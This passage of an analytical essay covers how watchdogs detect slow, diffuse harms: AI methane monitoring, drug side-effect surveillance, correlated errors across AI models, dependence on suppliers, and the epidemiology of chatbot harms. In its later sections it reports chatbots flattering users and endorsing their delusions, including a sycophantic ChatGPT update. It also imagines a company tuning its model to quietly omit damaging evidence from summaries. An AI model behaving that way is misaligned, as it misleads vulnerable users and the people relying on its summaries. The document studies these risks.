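Because plumes are rare, most alerts at the usual setting are false, as they are in searches of health surveys. False alerts matter less here because an analyst can reject one in minutes. An analyst who starts with the images the model ranks highest can find 500 plumes by checking about 1/22 as many images as they would otherwise need. A team of five can therefore do work that would have taken dozens of people.

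The model did almost as well at 697 sites that were not in its training data, where it found 78 per cent of plumes, so it had not simply memorised the known leaks. It is much less reliable for small leaks. When researchers released methane at known rates, it detected every release above 3 tonnes an hour but only 5 of the 13 between 0.75 and 2 tonnes an hour. More sensitive satellites can detect leaks of around 100 kilograms an hour, but even these work less well over cities and thick vegetation, and most satellites pass over at about noon.

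A second MARS model uses those more sensitive instruments and searches whole images instead of known sites. Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues (2025), in *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources*, tested it on 200 full images containing 311 plumes. A simple threshold found 225 plumes with 79,273 false alarms, while five AI models working together found 207 with 1,501 false alarms. Many of the errors came from cities, rivers and mountains, because the training images were mostly of places with oil and gas equipment. The researchers left each image's location out of the model's inputs because it might have learned to predict leaks only where analysts had found them before.

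Researchers can also get around that problem by training models on simulated leaks. In *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning*, Batchu, Conserva and colleagues (2026) inserted 3.6 million simulated plumes into real satellite data from around the world and trained a model to find them. Using aircraft measurements and other checks, they confirmed that the model could identify sources that earlier methods had missed.

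AI flagged 80 to 85 per cent of the confirmed methane detections at MARS before an expert looked at them, and it lets analysts process 12 to 15 times more data, according to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026). An analyst still checks every detection before UNEP sends an alert.

### From alert to repair

The most striking success is at Hassi Messaoud in Algeria, where a gas disposal site had leaked since at least 1999. MARS began sending alerts about the leak in June 2024, and it stopped that October, preventing emissions of about 27,500 tonnes of methane a year. Scientists had already found the leak in satellite images from 2021, but nobody kept telling the people in charge about it until 2024. UNEP staff trained Algerian officials in person and discussed the case with them, and the government appointed specific people to deal with alerts.

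Most alerts get no such attention. UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025) reports that only 1 per cent received a response in 2024 and just over 12 per cent a year later. UNEP (2026) put the figure at 13 per cent in June 2026, after more than 5,000 alerts to 33 countries. A response in these figures means only that somebody investigated and reported back. UNEP wants countries to respond to 80 per cent of major leaks by 2030, but only ten had reached that level.

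By November 2026, MARS had confirmed that operators had dealt with 46 major sources in 13 countries, as Sustainability Online reported in *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). That is about one for every hundred alerts, which understates the share of leaks dealt with, because many alerts concern the same leak. The model of Mateo-Garcia and colleagues produced 2,776 alerts covering 458 sources, or about six alerts each. If that ratio holds for the whole system, roughly one source in twenty has a confirmed repair. Some operators may also have made repairs without telling UNEP.

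The repairs vary widely. Růžička and colleagues say at least one would not have happened without their model, at an oilfield in Libya where wind had blown out a flare. The release lasted about four hours, and the operator relit the flare. UNEP says the repairs so far have done as much for the climate as taking 26 million cars off the road for a year. Any such total depends on how long each leak would have continued without an alert, which nobody can observe.

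Money and equipment do not explain which countries respond to methane alerts. Yemen has no methane detectors of its own, but its national oil company has investigated every alert and has sometimes shut down a field when repairs failed. The United States answered 2 per cent of its alerts, according to Earthworks, an environmental campaign group citing UNEP figures. One Stop ESG reports that a separate American pilot sent 60 notices about more than 50 sources in late 2025, leading to ten confirmed repairs within five months. Those sources may have been easier to fix, but the notices also identified the facility precisely, and someone followed them up.

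An alert has no legal force by itself, but governments can require operators to act on it. The EPA's Super Emitter Program, adopted in 2024, let approved outside groups report very large methane leaks and required operators to investigate within days. In October 2026 the EPA said it would propose rescinding the programme, according to Spark Climate Solutions' *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever*. If it is rescinded, more accurate detection will not replace the requirement to investigate.

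The International Energy Agency also found no sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025, though satellites detected fewer very large leaks in Algeria and Argentina. Officials in both countries have worked closely with MARS, and Argentina's provincial officials have answered every alert. Two countries are too few to show that the alerts caused the decline there, but any effect ought to appear first in countries that cooperate closely with MARS.

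Even an unanswered alert has some value as evidence. Unlike DuPont's files on PFOA, UNEP's alerts are public, and so is the record of whether anyone replied, so a future court could see when a company learned of a leak. The measurements also don't depend on the company's honesty. In Argentina's Neuquén province, an alert led inspectors to discover that an operator had released gas without burning it, contrary to what it had first reported.

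### Side effects of medicines

Drug regulators have used computers to search for harms for much longer than environmental agencies have. They receive reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies, more than a million a year in the United States. Nobody knows how many people took each drug without trouble, so analysts cannot calculate how often a side effect occurs. Instead, they compare how often it appears in the reports for different drugs. If 3 per cent of the reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 0.5 per cent for all other drugs, that drug deserves a closer look.

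The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which keeps the World Health Organization's database of such reports, improved on this comparison with a program called vigiRank. It also considers how complete and recent the reports are and how many countries they come from. In 2017 Ola Caster and colleagues reported that experts who followed its ranking had judged six of 194 pairs of a drug and a reaction, or 3.1 per cent, to be real signals of a possible danger. With the simpler method, in earlier years, they had found 19 signals among 1,592 pairs, or 1.2 per cent. The experts therefore spent less time on false leads, but they still reviewed about 30 for each signal they found.

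Algorithms have found at least one effect that nobody had noticed. In 2011 Nicholas Tatonetti and colleagues searched the US Food and Drug Administration's reports for patterns typical of disturbed blood sugar. They found a strong pattern among people who took both paroxetine, an antidepressant, and pravastatin, which lowers cholesterol. They then checked the medical records of 239 patients at three hospital systems and found that blood sugar rose after patients took the drugs together, especially in people with diabetes. Neither drug had that effect alone. A doctor would have had little reason to suspect the combination, since high blood sugar is common and neither drug seemed to cause it.

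There seems to be no well-documented case of AI warning a regulator about a dangerous drug earlier than existing methods would have. Researchers can feed old reports to a new model and show that it would have flagged a known danger months sooner, but they already know which drug turned out to be harmful. An analyst at the time would have seen that alert among many others. An attempt to get earlier warnings from Facebook and Twitter failed, and in 2018 Caster and colleagues advised against putting effort into such monitoring at the expense of other safety work.

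Newer AI can read the free text in side-effect reports, which older programs mostly ignored. In 2025 the Food and Drug Administration introduced Elsa, an internal assistant that can summarise these reports for its staff. This may well save time, but all these systems depend on someone suspecting the drug and reporting it. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are so common that few doctors would have blamed a pill for one. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a randomised trial, with a comparison group, revealed the risk. A reaction that appears twenty years after treatment is even less likely to be reported.

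### Twenty thousand emails

Regulators also have to listen to the public, and AI has made it easy to imitate the public. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted on a plan to phase out gas-powered water heaters and furnaces. KFI AM 640's *Bill Handel* (2026) explains that the proposed rules would have put fees on these appliances to encourage people to buy electric ones. Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, a typical slow and diffuse harm. Staff had worked on the rules for nearly two years.

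Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. The Los Angeles Times later found from public records that the comments had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for "grassroots" campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign, according to Government Technology's version of the story. The board rejected the rules seven to five. Canary Media reports that environmental and health groups have asked state and local officials to investigate whether much of the opposition was fake.

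It is not clear how many of the messages AI wrote, or how many of the named senders knew about them. If residents who disliked the rules used software to write their comments, they were doing what people have long done with form letters. Sending comments in the names of people who never agreed to them is fraud, and it does not require AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Investigators could spot many of the fakes because they repeated the same text. AI can word every message differently, which removes that clue and makes it harder for staff to set duplicates aside.

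The emails may have changed the result in Los Angeles, since the rules would have passed if two members had voted the other way. Most board members are local elected politicians, who have reason to care how many voters seem angry. But the rules had other powerful opponents. The local gas utility, SoCalGas, had objected in October 2024 that an earlier draft would affect about 10 million appliances and place heavy burdens on consumers, and LAist's *As SoCal air regulators try to phase out polluting appliances* describes a wider campaign by the gas lobby. Some members might have voted no without the emails. KFI's headline said that AI-written emails had "stopped a law", but the evidence doesn't establish that.

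People with genuine grievances also use AI to write to regulators. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that AI had helped to write about 18 per cent of the text in complaints to the American consumer finance regulator by late 2024. Clear accounts of real problems are useful to an agency, which could search for clusters of complaints as a reporter could search court files. This only works if the complainants exist, which an agency can check by contacting a random sample of the people who wrote in. For 20,000 emails, the check might take a few days, and the agency needs to do it before the vote.

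## If watchdogs rely on the same few AI systems, do they miss the same harms?

Scientists reviewing papers, reporters searching leaked files and inspectors choosing factories to visit used to make different mistakes because they worked in different ways. If they all use AI models from a few companies, they may start to make the same mistakes. They would also depend on those companies, which somebody could pressure.

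Independence of interest, which Robert Kehoe lacked, means not depending on the party being watched. Independence of error is separate, and means that when one watchdog misses a harm, the others are no more likely to miss it too. In 1955 the only research available on leaded petrol was industry-funded, so honest health officials in many countries could all repeat Kehoe's mistake, even if they had no ties to the lead industry.

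### Five watchdogs

Suppose five watchdogs each have a 30 per cent chance of noticing a harm. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent, so at least one notices it about 83 per cent of the time.

Now suppose all five use one AI system to decide what deserves attention. Half the time, they all follow the system, so either all five notice the harm, with a 30 per cent chance, or none does. The rest of the time they act independently, as before. The chance that at least one notices is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.83, or 57 per cent. Each watchdog is as likely to notice the harm as before, but the chance that nobody notices has risen from 17 to 43 per cent.

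AI would presumably make each watchdog better as well. If *p* is each watchdog's chance of noticing, *n* the number of watchdogs and *c* the share of the time that they all have the same outcome, the chance that at least one notices is:

*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)

With *p* at 50 per cent and *c* at one half, this comes to 73 per cent, still below the original 83. If *q* is each watchdog's chance of missing the harm, the total returns to 83 per cent when *q* + *q*^5 = 0.336, which gives a *q* of about 0.33. Each watchdog would need a 67 per cent chance of noticing the harm, more than double its chance without AI.

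| Each watchdog's chance of noticing | How often all five have the same outcome | Chance that at least one notices |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Only by coincidence | 83% |
| 30% | Half the time | 57% |
| 50% | Half the time | 73% |
| 67% | Half the time | 83% |
| 50% | 29% of the time | 83% |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The last row shows that shared AI could also bring more harms to light than before, if it raised each watchdog's chance of detecting a harm to 50 per cent and tied their outcomes together less than about 29 per cent of the time.

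The example covers only noticing a harm, where one success is enough. Correcting the harm also requires someone to measure it, publicise it and prove it, and these steps are more likely to all succeed if their outcomes are correlated. If each step succeeds half the time, independently of the others, all three succeed in 12.5 per cent of cases. If they succeed or fail together in half of cases and are independent in the rest, the figure is 31 per cent. But none of these steps can begin until somebody has noticed the harm.

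### What ten opinions are worth

After someone notices a harm, people usually have to combine several judgments of how bad it is. A regulator might average the risk estimates of ten research teams, expecting that some will be too high and others too low. The more the teams' errors resemble each other, the less they cancel out. If *N* equally accurate estimates have errors with an average correlation of *r*, their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

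*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*)

The effective number of sources is the number of independent estimates whose average would have the same variance, a measure of how widely errors spread, as the average of *N* correlated ones. If each estimate's error has variance *v* and any two errors have correlation *r*, the average of *N* estimates has variance *v* × (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*) / *N*. The average of *M* independent estimates has variance *v* / *M*. The two are equal when *M* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*). Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand would be equivalent to slightly less than two.

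The formula works for averaged judgments, but it gives the wrong chance that at least one watchdog will notice a harm. In the example where five watchdogs share an outcome half the time, the correlation between any two is 0.5, so they count as about 1.7 independent watchdogs. This implies that the harm would be noticed 45 per cent of the time, but the correct figure is 57 per cent. The chance that a harm escapes everyone depends on how often all the watchdogs fail together, which can't be calculated from the average correlation between pairs alone.

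### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In one set of results, covering 71 models, each question had three wrong answers. Pairs chose the same one 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set, covering 349 models and questions with more options, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

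Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

Some of this agreement is not very worrying. Good tests include tempting wrong answers, and some may tempt people as much as models. Answer keys also contain some errors, and two good models marked wrong on those questions will agree because both are right. The comparison was with random guessing, so it does not show that models' errors are more alike than those of human experts.

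Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each used AI to pick the top quarter of applicants to interview. If 20 employers had ranked people at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent received none. An applicant gets an interview if any one employer picks them, much as a harm is detected if any one watchdog notices it. Some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuited to the job, though, so not all of the shared rejections were mistakes.

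Forecasting is closer to what watchdogs do, because the answer is not yet known. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of a yes for 568 yes-or-no questions that had since been settled. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. By the formula for averaged judgments, the three models together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three tended to overestimate the chance of a yes.

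The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how similarly the models reason. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, so when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Human forecasters typically have error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from these 568 questions.

Shared errors in AI matter more if people adopt them. Spiro examined 179 questions on the forecasting website Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards those the models would have produced, but no more than expected if both were moving towards the truth. The test was weak, with only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, and it used forecasts from early 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long. Metaculus forecasters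 were also much more accurate than the models, so they had less reason to defer to the models than a busy reporter or junior official might.

These models are old. A newer study, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), tested four small open models on questions about common misconceptions. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten copies of one model were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, while ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.40 would be worth about 2.2. Increasing the number of copies from 5 to 40 did not make their combined answers more accurate.

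Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to preference training, in which developers adjust a model to give the kinds of answers that people or other models rate highly. This training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one family of models, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger version. Developers use it to make chatbots helpful and safe, so they are unlikely to give it up. Questions about misconceptions may overstate the problem, because models learn many of the same myths from the internet.

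None of these studies tested the large models that newsrooms and courts were using in late 2026. Those models make fewer mistakes, but if the pattern Kim and colleagues found still holds, they share more of the mistakes they still make.

### A second company may not give a second opinion

The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. People with similar training find the same things hard. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that AI makes the problem of shared mistakes worse, because two organisations can have separate staff, managers and budgets and still use models that learned from the same data.

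More mistakes go uncaught when two AI systems tend to fail on the same analyses. Suppose a laboratory's AI makes a mistake in 10 per cent of its analyses, and a regulator's AI has a 50 per cent chance of missing each one. If the two fail independently, 5 per cent of analyses will contain an uncaught mistake. Now suppose half of the analyses are difficult. The laboratory's AI makes mistakes in 18 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the others, and the regulator's AI misses 90 per cent of the mistakes in the difficult analyses and 10 per cent in the others. Averaged across the two groups, the rates are still 10 and 50 per cent, but 8.2 per cent of analyses now contain an uncaught mistake.

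Ghanem proposes a way to test whether a regulator's AI shares a weakness with a laboratory's AI. Someone plants mistakes in a set of documents without using the laboratory's AI, then compares how often the regulator's AI misses those mistakes with how often it misses the laboratory's own. If it misses the laboratory's mistakes more often, the two systems share a weakness. Ghanem's argument is about AI that writes, defends and attacks software, and nobody has yet measured whether models in those three roles fail together.

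Some shared failures come from gaps in the data, and changing models cannot fix them. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied the chance that several models all fail on the same case, which is what matters for noticing a harm. If a failure comes from randomness in training, retraining on the same records can produce a model that gets the case right. If the records contain no similar cases, every model trained on them may fail.

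Suppose a chemical harms one person in a thousand, and five watchdogs share one random sample of 1,000 people. There is a 37 per cent chance that the sample includes no victims, in which case all five watchdogs will miss the harm, whatever software they use. If each watchdog collects its own random sample of 1,000 people, the chance that all five samples lack a victim is 0.7 per cent. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no method can do without this extra data.

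A study of residents who drank water contaminated with C8 in and around West Virginia included nearly 70,000 people. A random national survey of 10,000 Americans would have included about two of them, far too few to reveal a higher rate of kidney cancer. Five agencies analysing that survey with five different AI systems would all have missed the higher rate, because they would have had data on the same two people.

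### How reporters lost their satellite pictures

Watchdogs can also lose their independence of interest through a supplier. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which had already blocked most Western media. Reporters relied on commercial satellite images, many of them from Planet Labs, a Californian company whose satellites photograph most of the world's land every day. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) describes what reporters found in the first days. Before the Pentagon had given details, CNN showed the smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. Several news organisations found that the United States had probably carried out a strike on a school that killed 175 people. The Pentagon at first disputed this finding.

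On 6 March Planet Labs began delaying new images of parts of the region by four days. Five days later it extended the delay to two weeks and included all of Iran. On 4 April it told customers it would indefinitely withhold images taken since 9 March because the US government had asked all satellite companies to do so (Ismail Shakil, Reuters, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, 2026). The company said it would still release some images case by case, if urgently needed or in the public interest.

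The request was for voluntary cooperation. American satellite companies need a licence that lets the government order them to withhold images for national security, but the government has never formally used that power. It has other ways to persuade them, since it is their largest customer, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarises an opinion piece in The New York Times.

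Iran was attacking American bases and could have used the pictures to choose targets, so there was a real reason for caution. CJR reports no evidence that Iran had used pictures from American companies, and Iran had satellite images of its own. Sam Lair, a researcher on weapons proliferation, said a two-week delay would have solved the targeting problem, and guessed that the indefinite delay had more to do with embarrassment. American officials declined to explain.

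Despite the restriction, reporters at The Washington Post located 128 images that Iranian media had published and checked 109 of them against pictures from a European public satellite, as Kelevitch (2026) recounts in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*. They found damage to 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than the government had acknowledged. Iran had chosen which images to publish, and the reporters used older Planet Labs images to find ten more damaged structures that Iran's pictures did not show.

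Planet Labs had made about 250,000 of the images available again by early July, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026). By November it had only partly restored access to the region, and the restrictions had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. A four-month delay matters much less for a slow harm than for a disputed air strike. A scientist studying illness around a factory can usually wait for old pictures, as long as somebody kept them and eventually releases them.

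### If the supplier provided AI

CNTI compares the Planet Labs case with newsrooms' growing dependence on technology companies for AI, though the comparison is speculative. For example, a newspaper using a company's AI to search millions of leaked government files could lose access halfway through. It would then have to move the files to another system or go back to reading them by hand.

A laboratory could be unable to repeat its own work if a company withdrew or altered the model that had classified its data. AI companies also limit what their models will say about poisons to keep people from making weapons, and those limits might block a toxicologist who needs to ask about some of the same chemicals. Losing AI would mostly slow a court down, since it would still have its judges and files. A court would have a harder problem if the company that supplied its AI were also the defendant.

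Users would notice a refusal or a loss of service, and Planet Labs told its customers what it was doing and why. A change in how a model summarises documents would be much harder to notice. If an AI company adjusted its model to play down evidence against a government or the company itself, a reporter would still receive a fluent summary and might never learn what was missing. A watchdog could guard against this by regularly having the model summarise documents its staff have already read, and checking whether the summaries still include the damaging passages.

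### Open models, several suppliers and original records

The most direct protection against pressure on a supplier is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. No company can withdraw it or change it remotely, so a laboratory can keep the same version for years. A newsroom's documents can stay in the building. But running a good model takes equipment and technical staff, which a local paper with three reporters is unlikely to have. Open models also do little to prevent shared errors. Begin and colleagues found their correlations in open models, and if every watchdog downloads the most popular one, they may all miss the same harms.

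Another reply is to use several suppliers, but this helps against pressure only if they do not all answer to the same people. In July 2026 the Council of the European Union granted an American request, made on 26 May, to delay some images from Europe's public satellites. According to Geoawesome, the delay was only 24 hours and covered one area in the Sea of Oman. But it affected the satellite that The Washington Post had used to check Iran's pictures. Suppliers in rival countries are less likely to give way to the same request. According to the New York Times piece, a former American official said Chinese companies had quickly offered images of places that American companies had stopped covering. A newsroom that switched to them would have to worry about what China wanted to hide, but China and the United States will seldom want to hide the same thing.

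Kelevitch similarly argues that Gulf states that have looked for alternatives to American images have mostly exchanged dependence on Washington for dependence on Finnish export rules, Chinese rockets and Turkish priorities.

Using different models also reduces shared errors somewhat, as the fall in correlation from 0.68 to 0.40 suggests. Simpler methods can provide part of this benefit. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Tools that follow fixed rules, such as programs that look up legal citations, also help because their failures have different causes.

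People can also supply independent judgment, provided they form it before seeing the AI's answer. A judge who reads an AI summary and then skims the file will tend to look for what the summary mentions. Random checks of material the AI ranked low would also catch more harms if each watchdog chose a different sample.

All of these checks still depend on what the records contain. The strongest protection against shared errors is to go back to original documents, interview people or take new measurements, as Clair Patterson did when he measured the lead in old ice instead of reanalysing Kehoe's data. This is the most expensive option, and sometimes it is possible only because somebody had already collected the evidence for another purpose. The Washington Post could check Iran's pictures because a European public programme routinely photographed the same places.

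## Could independent researchers measure a slow harm caused by AI?

Nobody outside the AI companies keeps a detailed record of how people use chatbots. If chatbots were making teenagers slightly more likely to become depressed, researchers would have to notice the rise in depression, measure it and attribute it to chatbots, but the companies that make the chatbots would hold the best evidence.

Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, propose studying AI much as epidemiologists study air pollution. They do not assume that AI is toxic, since it can improve health as well as damage it, and moderate use might help the same person heavy use would harm.

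### People who never use AI

Air pollution researchers distinguish the concentration of a pollutant in a city's air from the amount a resident breathes in. Parikh and colleagues draw the same distinction for AI. *Personal exposure* is someone's own deliberate use, such as asking a chatbot about a rash. *Ambient exposure* comes from the AI that institutions and other people use. Even if someone has never opened ChatGPT, an AI system may assess their insurance claim, help set their waiting time in an emergency department or choose what appears in their social media feed.

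This makes non-users an imperfect comparison group. Suppose that without AI, 10 per cent of teenagers would become depressed in a given year, that AI-curated feeds raise this to 12 per cent for everyone, and that using a chatbot raises it to 13 per cent. A study comparing chatbot users with non-users would find a difference of one percentage point and miss the two points caused by the feeds. Robert Kehoe made a similar mistake when he compared lead workers with other people who had also been breathing lead.

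Researchers have to compare places or periods to measure ambient exposure. Parikh and colleagues suggest using differences in regulation. China, for example, requires companies to let people opt out of recommendation algorithms, while many poorer countries have no law specific to AI. But these countries differ in many other ways, and an update to a popular model can affect millions of people at once, wherever they live.

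AI is also starting to generate data in the records that researchers would use to look for harm. Where many people die outside the health system, algorithms already estimate the causes of death. If an algorithm changed, researchers could mistake the effect for a change in what people are dying of.

### Noticing the harm

People who slowly come to depend on a chatbot may not notice. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) spent six months studying 18 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with work, study or planning and drifted into personal matters. "I don't think I actually realized it was happening," one said. Vecchione and colleagues argue that safety checks mostly look for bad replies in a crisis, so they miss reliance that deepens over weeks. Eighteen volunteers can't show how common this is, and only eight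 of them kept diaries.

Severe cases are easier to notice. A support group called the Human Line Project used a form on its website to collect accounts from people who believed a chatbot had harmed their own mental health or that of someone they knew. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these accounts, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians judged that 102 of the accounts described delusions, most often grandiose ones, and that the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs in 50 of those. More than half of the 185 accounts described social isolation, about a sixth described the loss of a job, and four described a suicide.

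These accounts are a good reason to investigate, but they can't show how often chatbots cause such harm, or whether they cause it at all. Everyone in the sample had come forward to report harm, so there was no comparison group, and nobody checked the accounts against medical records. The two raters often disagreed about whether an account described a delusion. Morrin and colleagues call the findings preliminary. One co-author heads the Human Line Project, and two others have OpenAI funding for separate research, so the study has ties to both campaigners and the industry.

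Where people gave a date, the harm had mostly begun between April and September 2025. This timing suggests a possible link to an update that OpenAI admitted in April had made ChatGPT *sycophantic*, meaning too ready to agree with users and flatter them. But chatbot use was growing anyway, and the form went online only in August 2025, so people may have been more likely to report something recent.

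To count cases, doctors also have to agree on what a case is. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) considers whether "AI psychosis" should become a diagnosis. A diagnosis would encourage doctors to ask patients about chatbots and would let regulators log cases consistently. But the name implies a cause that nobody has established, and it could draw attention away from more common problems such as dependence. Agreed criteria for reporting cases would provide much of the benefit without anyone having to establish the cause first.

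### Measuring its size

A rising number of reports could mean that chatbots have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that reporters have become more interested. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose separating the amount of harm from the amount of exposure. In their main example, they count conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm, and ask how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

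| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with such a reply | 60% | 33% | roughly halved |

On these estimates, the average conversation became safer while the total number of bad replies rose. Mengesha and colleagues have only medium confidence in this result. After allowing for errors in their inputs, they estimated a 59 per cent chance that exposure was rising while harm per conversation was falling, and a 32 per cent chance that the trend was too unclear to classify.

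Almost everything in the calculation comes from OpenAI. The company reported that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and Mengesha and colleagues applied that figure to every chatbot in both years. The threefold rise in conversations therefore reflects only the growth in users. The improvement in replies comes from OpenAI's grading of its own models. The method doesn't count injuries, and it probably overstates how often ordinary conversations went wrong, because OpenAI graded the models on conversations it described as "challenging".

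News reports give a much smaller number. After removing duplicates and general articles from one public database of AI incidents, Mengesha and colleagues found one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. Such databases are biased towards sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow, diffuse harms, such as when a teenager gradually stops seeing friends.

OpenAI has also estimated that 0.07 per cent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Au Yeung and colleagues calculate that this is about 560,000 of its 800 million users. Nobody outside the company has checked OpenAI's estimate. Even if it is right, some people in any population that large would be psychotic or manic in a given week without chatbots. To estimate how many cases chatbots cause, researchers would need the rate among similar people who do not use them.

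Company data leave out people who don't use AI. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying the effects of smoking only in people who buy cigarettes. Surveys of the whole population include non-users, but Parikh and colleagues know of no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health.

### Attributing depression to chatbots

Parikh and colleagues outline a study that could test whether chatbots cause depression. Researchers would recruit 13- to 17-year-olds who had never been diagnosed with depression and track their chatbot use for a year, using questionnaires and phone software that records which apps they open. They would then count how many of the teenagers became depressed, defined as scoring at least 11 on a standard questionnaire or being diagnosed by a doctor. They would also record each teenager's earlier mental health, family circumstances, friendships and social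 media use.

They need all that information because unhappy teenagers may turn to chatbots for comfort. Suppose chatbots have no effect on depression, and that 30 per cent of lonely teenagers become depressed in a year, compared with 8 per cent of others. If a tenth of light users and a fifth of heavy users were lonely to begin with, 10.2 per cent of light users and 12.4 per cent of heavy users will become depressed. A researcher who ignored loneliness would conclude that heavy use raises the risk of depression by about a fifth.

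Comparing lonely heavy users with lonely light users would remove that error, but loneliness can also change during the year. A teenager who feels low in February may use a chatbot more in March, which may affect how they feel in April. If researchers ignore the February mood, they may blame the chatbot for a low mood that began before the March use. But if they compare only teenagers with the same mood in February, they may miss harm that chatbot use in January had already done.

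One solution, called a marginal structural model, gives extra weight to teenagers whose use was unusual for someone with their history, such as those who felt low but hardly used a chatbot. In the weighted sample, heavy and light users have similar histories. The weighting accounts only for what the researchers measured, so an unrecorded family crisis could still increase both chatbot use and depression.

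Researchers would also have to account for the activities that chatbot use replaces. A teenager who spends two hours a night with a chatbot has less time for sleep, friends and social media. If the teenager becomes depressed, the cause might be lost sleep rather than anything the chatbot wrote. The difference would matter to a regulator, because a limit on late-night use would help with lost sleep, while better replies would help if the chatbot's writing were the cause.

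### When the chatbot changes during the study

Companies can replace a model several times in a year, usually without changing the product's name. Suppose one version raises users' chance of becoming depressed within six months from 5 to 7 per cent, and its replacement lowers it from 5 to 3 per cent over the next six months. A study comparing users with non-users at the end of the year will find no effect, because just under 10 per cent of each group will have become depressed. Chatbots also adapt to each user, so two teenagers who each send 50 messages a day to the same model may have very different conversations.

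Researchers can sometimes use a chatbot update to measure harm. If one company's chatbot became more sycophantic in a particular week, they could compare how its users changed with how users of another company's chatbot changed over the same weeks. Heese and colleagues used this method to study newspaper closures. The method requires an exact record of who had which version and when, and it works best for effects that appear within weeks.

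Studying what successive versions have in common would help researchers detect slower effects. Doll and Hill did not need to know which brand each patient had smoked in 1925, because the brands shared the property that caused cancer. If a chatbot harms people by being always available and usually agreeable, a long study could detect the harm across many versions. A harm peculiar to one model would be harder to detect, because the company might withdraw that model before the study ended.

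### What trials and longer studies have found

The longest randomised trials of chatbots have lasted only weeks. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, reports a four-week trial in which people who used a chatbot more ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. But participants chose how much to use it, so, as in any comparison of heavy and light users, the heavier use may not have caused these outcomes. Those who fared worst tended to have used companion chatbots before or to form attachments easily, which suggests that part of the difference existed before the trial.

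Trials also need a control group that stays away from AI. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) point out that the control group in an earlier trial was told to use AI as usual. In their own trial, they compared people who talked to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, with people who did a task without AI, and checked compliance daily. This is a fairer test of a few weeks' use, but researchers could not ask teenagers to avoid AI for ten years.

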